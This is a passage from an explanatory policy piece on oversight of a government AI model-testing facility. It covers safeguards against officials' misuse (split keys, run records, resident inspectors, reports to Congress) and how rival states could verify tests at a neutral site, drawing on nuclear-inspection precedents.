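| Managers hide a theft or an accident | Resident inspectors from another body | Inspectors may grow too close to the staff |
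| Officials use a model they received only for testing | A key split between two organisations, and a record of every run | Both organisations may obey the same president |
| Staff keep a forbidden copy | A limit on copies, with surprise searches | A search can't prove that no copy exists elsewhere |
| Officials favour or punish a developer | Published criteria, written reasons and an appeal | The reasons may be secret |
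| The tests are poor | An outside assessor with its own tests | The assessor may depend on the same sponsor |
| The public can't judge the operator | A published summary of each test | Readers can't check what it leaves out |

With a split key, the site would store the weights encrypted, and its computers could decrypt them only when the operator and an independent body both supplied their parts of the key. An agency then couldn't quietly start a stored model for its own purposes. Staff who were already running the model could still ask it forbidden questions, so the independent body should also keep the record of each run.

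The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is a good example for the facility's inspectors to follow. Congress created it in 1988 to oversee safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. Its inspectors work permanently at some of them, including Los Alamos, and the board publishes regular reports despite the secrecy of the work. It can't close a site, but the energy secretary has to accept or reject its recommendations publicly. A similar board for AI could report, without revealing anything about a model, that a facility had too few guards or had lost track of a storage drive.

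Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, can read classified records and report to Congress. They are better suited to investigating misuse than to judging model tests, which takes specialist skills. They are also at risk of being fired by the president whose officials they investigate. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, and a judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate those who had sued.

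Congress can also require an annual report, with a classified version for the intelligence committees and a shorter public one. The report should include counts that officials would find hard to obscure, such as the number of models received, copies destroyed, times anyone ran a model outside a test, and software flaws the government did not disclose. Congress could use these numbers to decide whether to renew the facility's funding. The report would be much less useful for stopping an urgent abuse, because it might arrive a year too late.

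### A site that rival states could trust

Allies can test models together without an international body. The American and British institutes jointly examined a Claude model and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Rivals such as the United States and China would each need far more proof that the model under test was the one the other side actually used, that nobody had tampered with the machines, and that their own secrets were safe.

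A neutral test environment is meant to prove these things without requiring either side to trust the other. One proposed arrangement guards against theft from the room by having the inspecting side run the machines while the developer's side controls everything around them. The developer's side also needs to check the machines, so the inspectors could bring ten identical ones and let the other side choose five at random to take apart. If the inspectors had tampered with two of the ten, the other side would have about a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one. A hash could later identify the tested model.

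The two sides also have to limit what the result reveals, since a detailed report on a model's hacking ability would help the rival's spies. To address the same problem in nuclear inspections, American, Russian and international experts developed equipment between 1996 and 2002 that could measure a sealed container of weapons material and show only a green or red light. An AI test could likewise report only whether a model had stayed below an agreed limit. The nuclear equipment worked in demonstrations, but the governments never put it into regular use.

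A neutral site can test only the models that states bring to it. A government could submit a harmless model and keep a dangerous one at home, and unlike nuclear material, a hidden copy of a model gives off no radiation that an inspector could detect. Rival states would also need some way to monitor each other's large data centres, which would be much harder to negotiate than a shared building.
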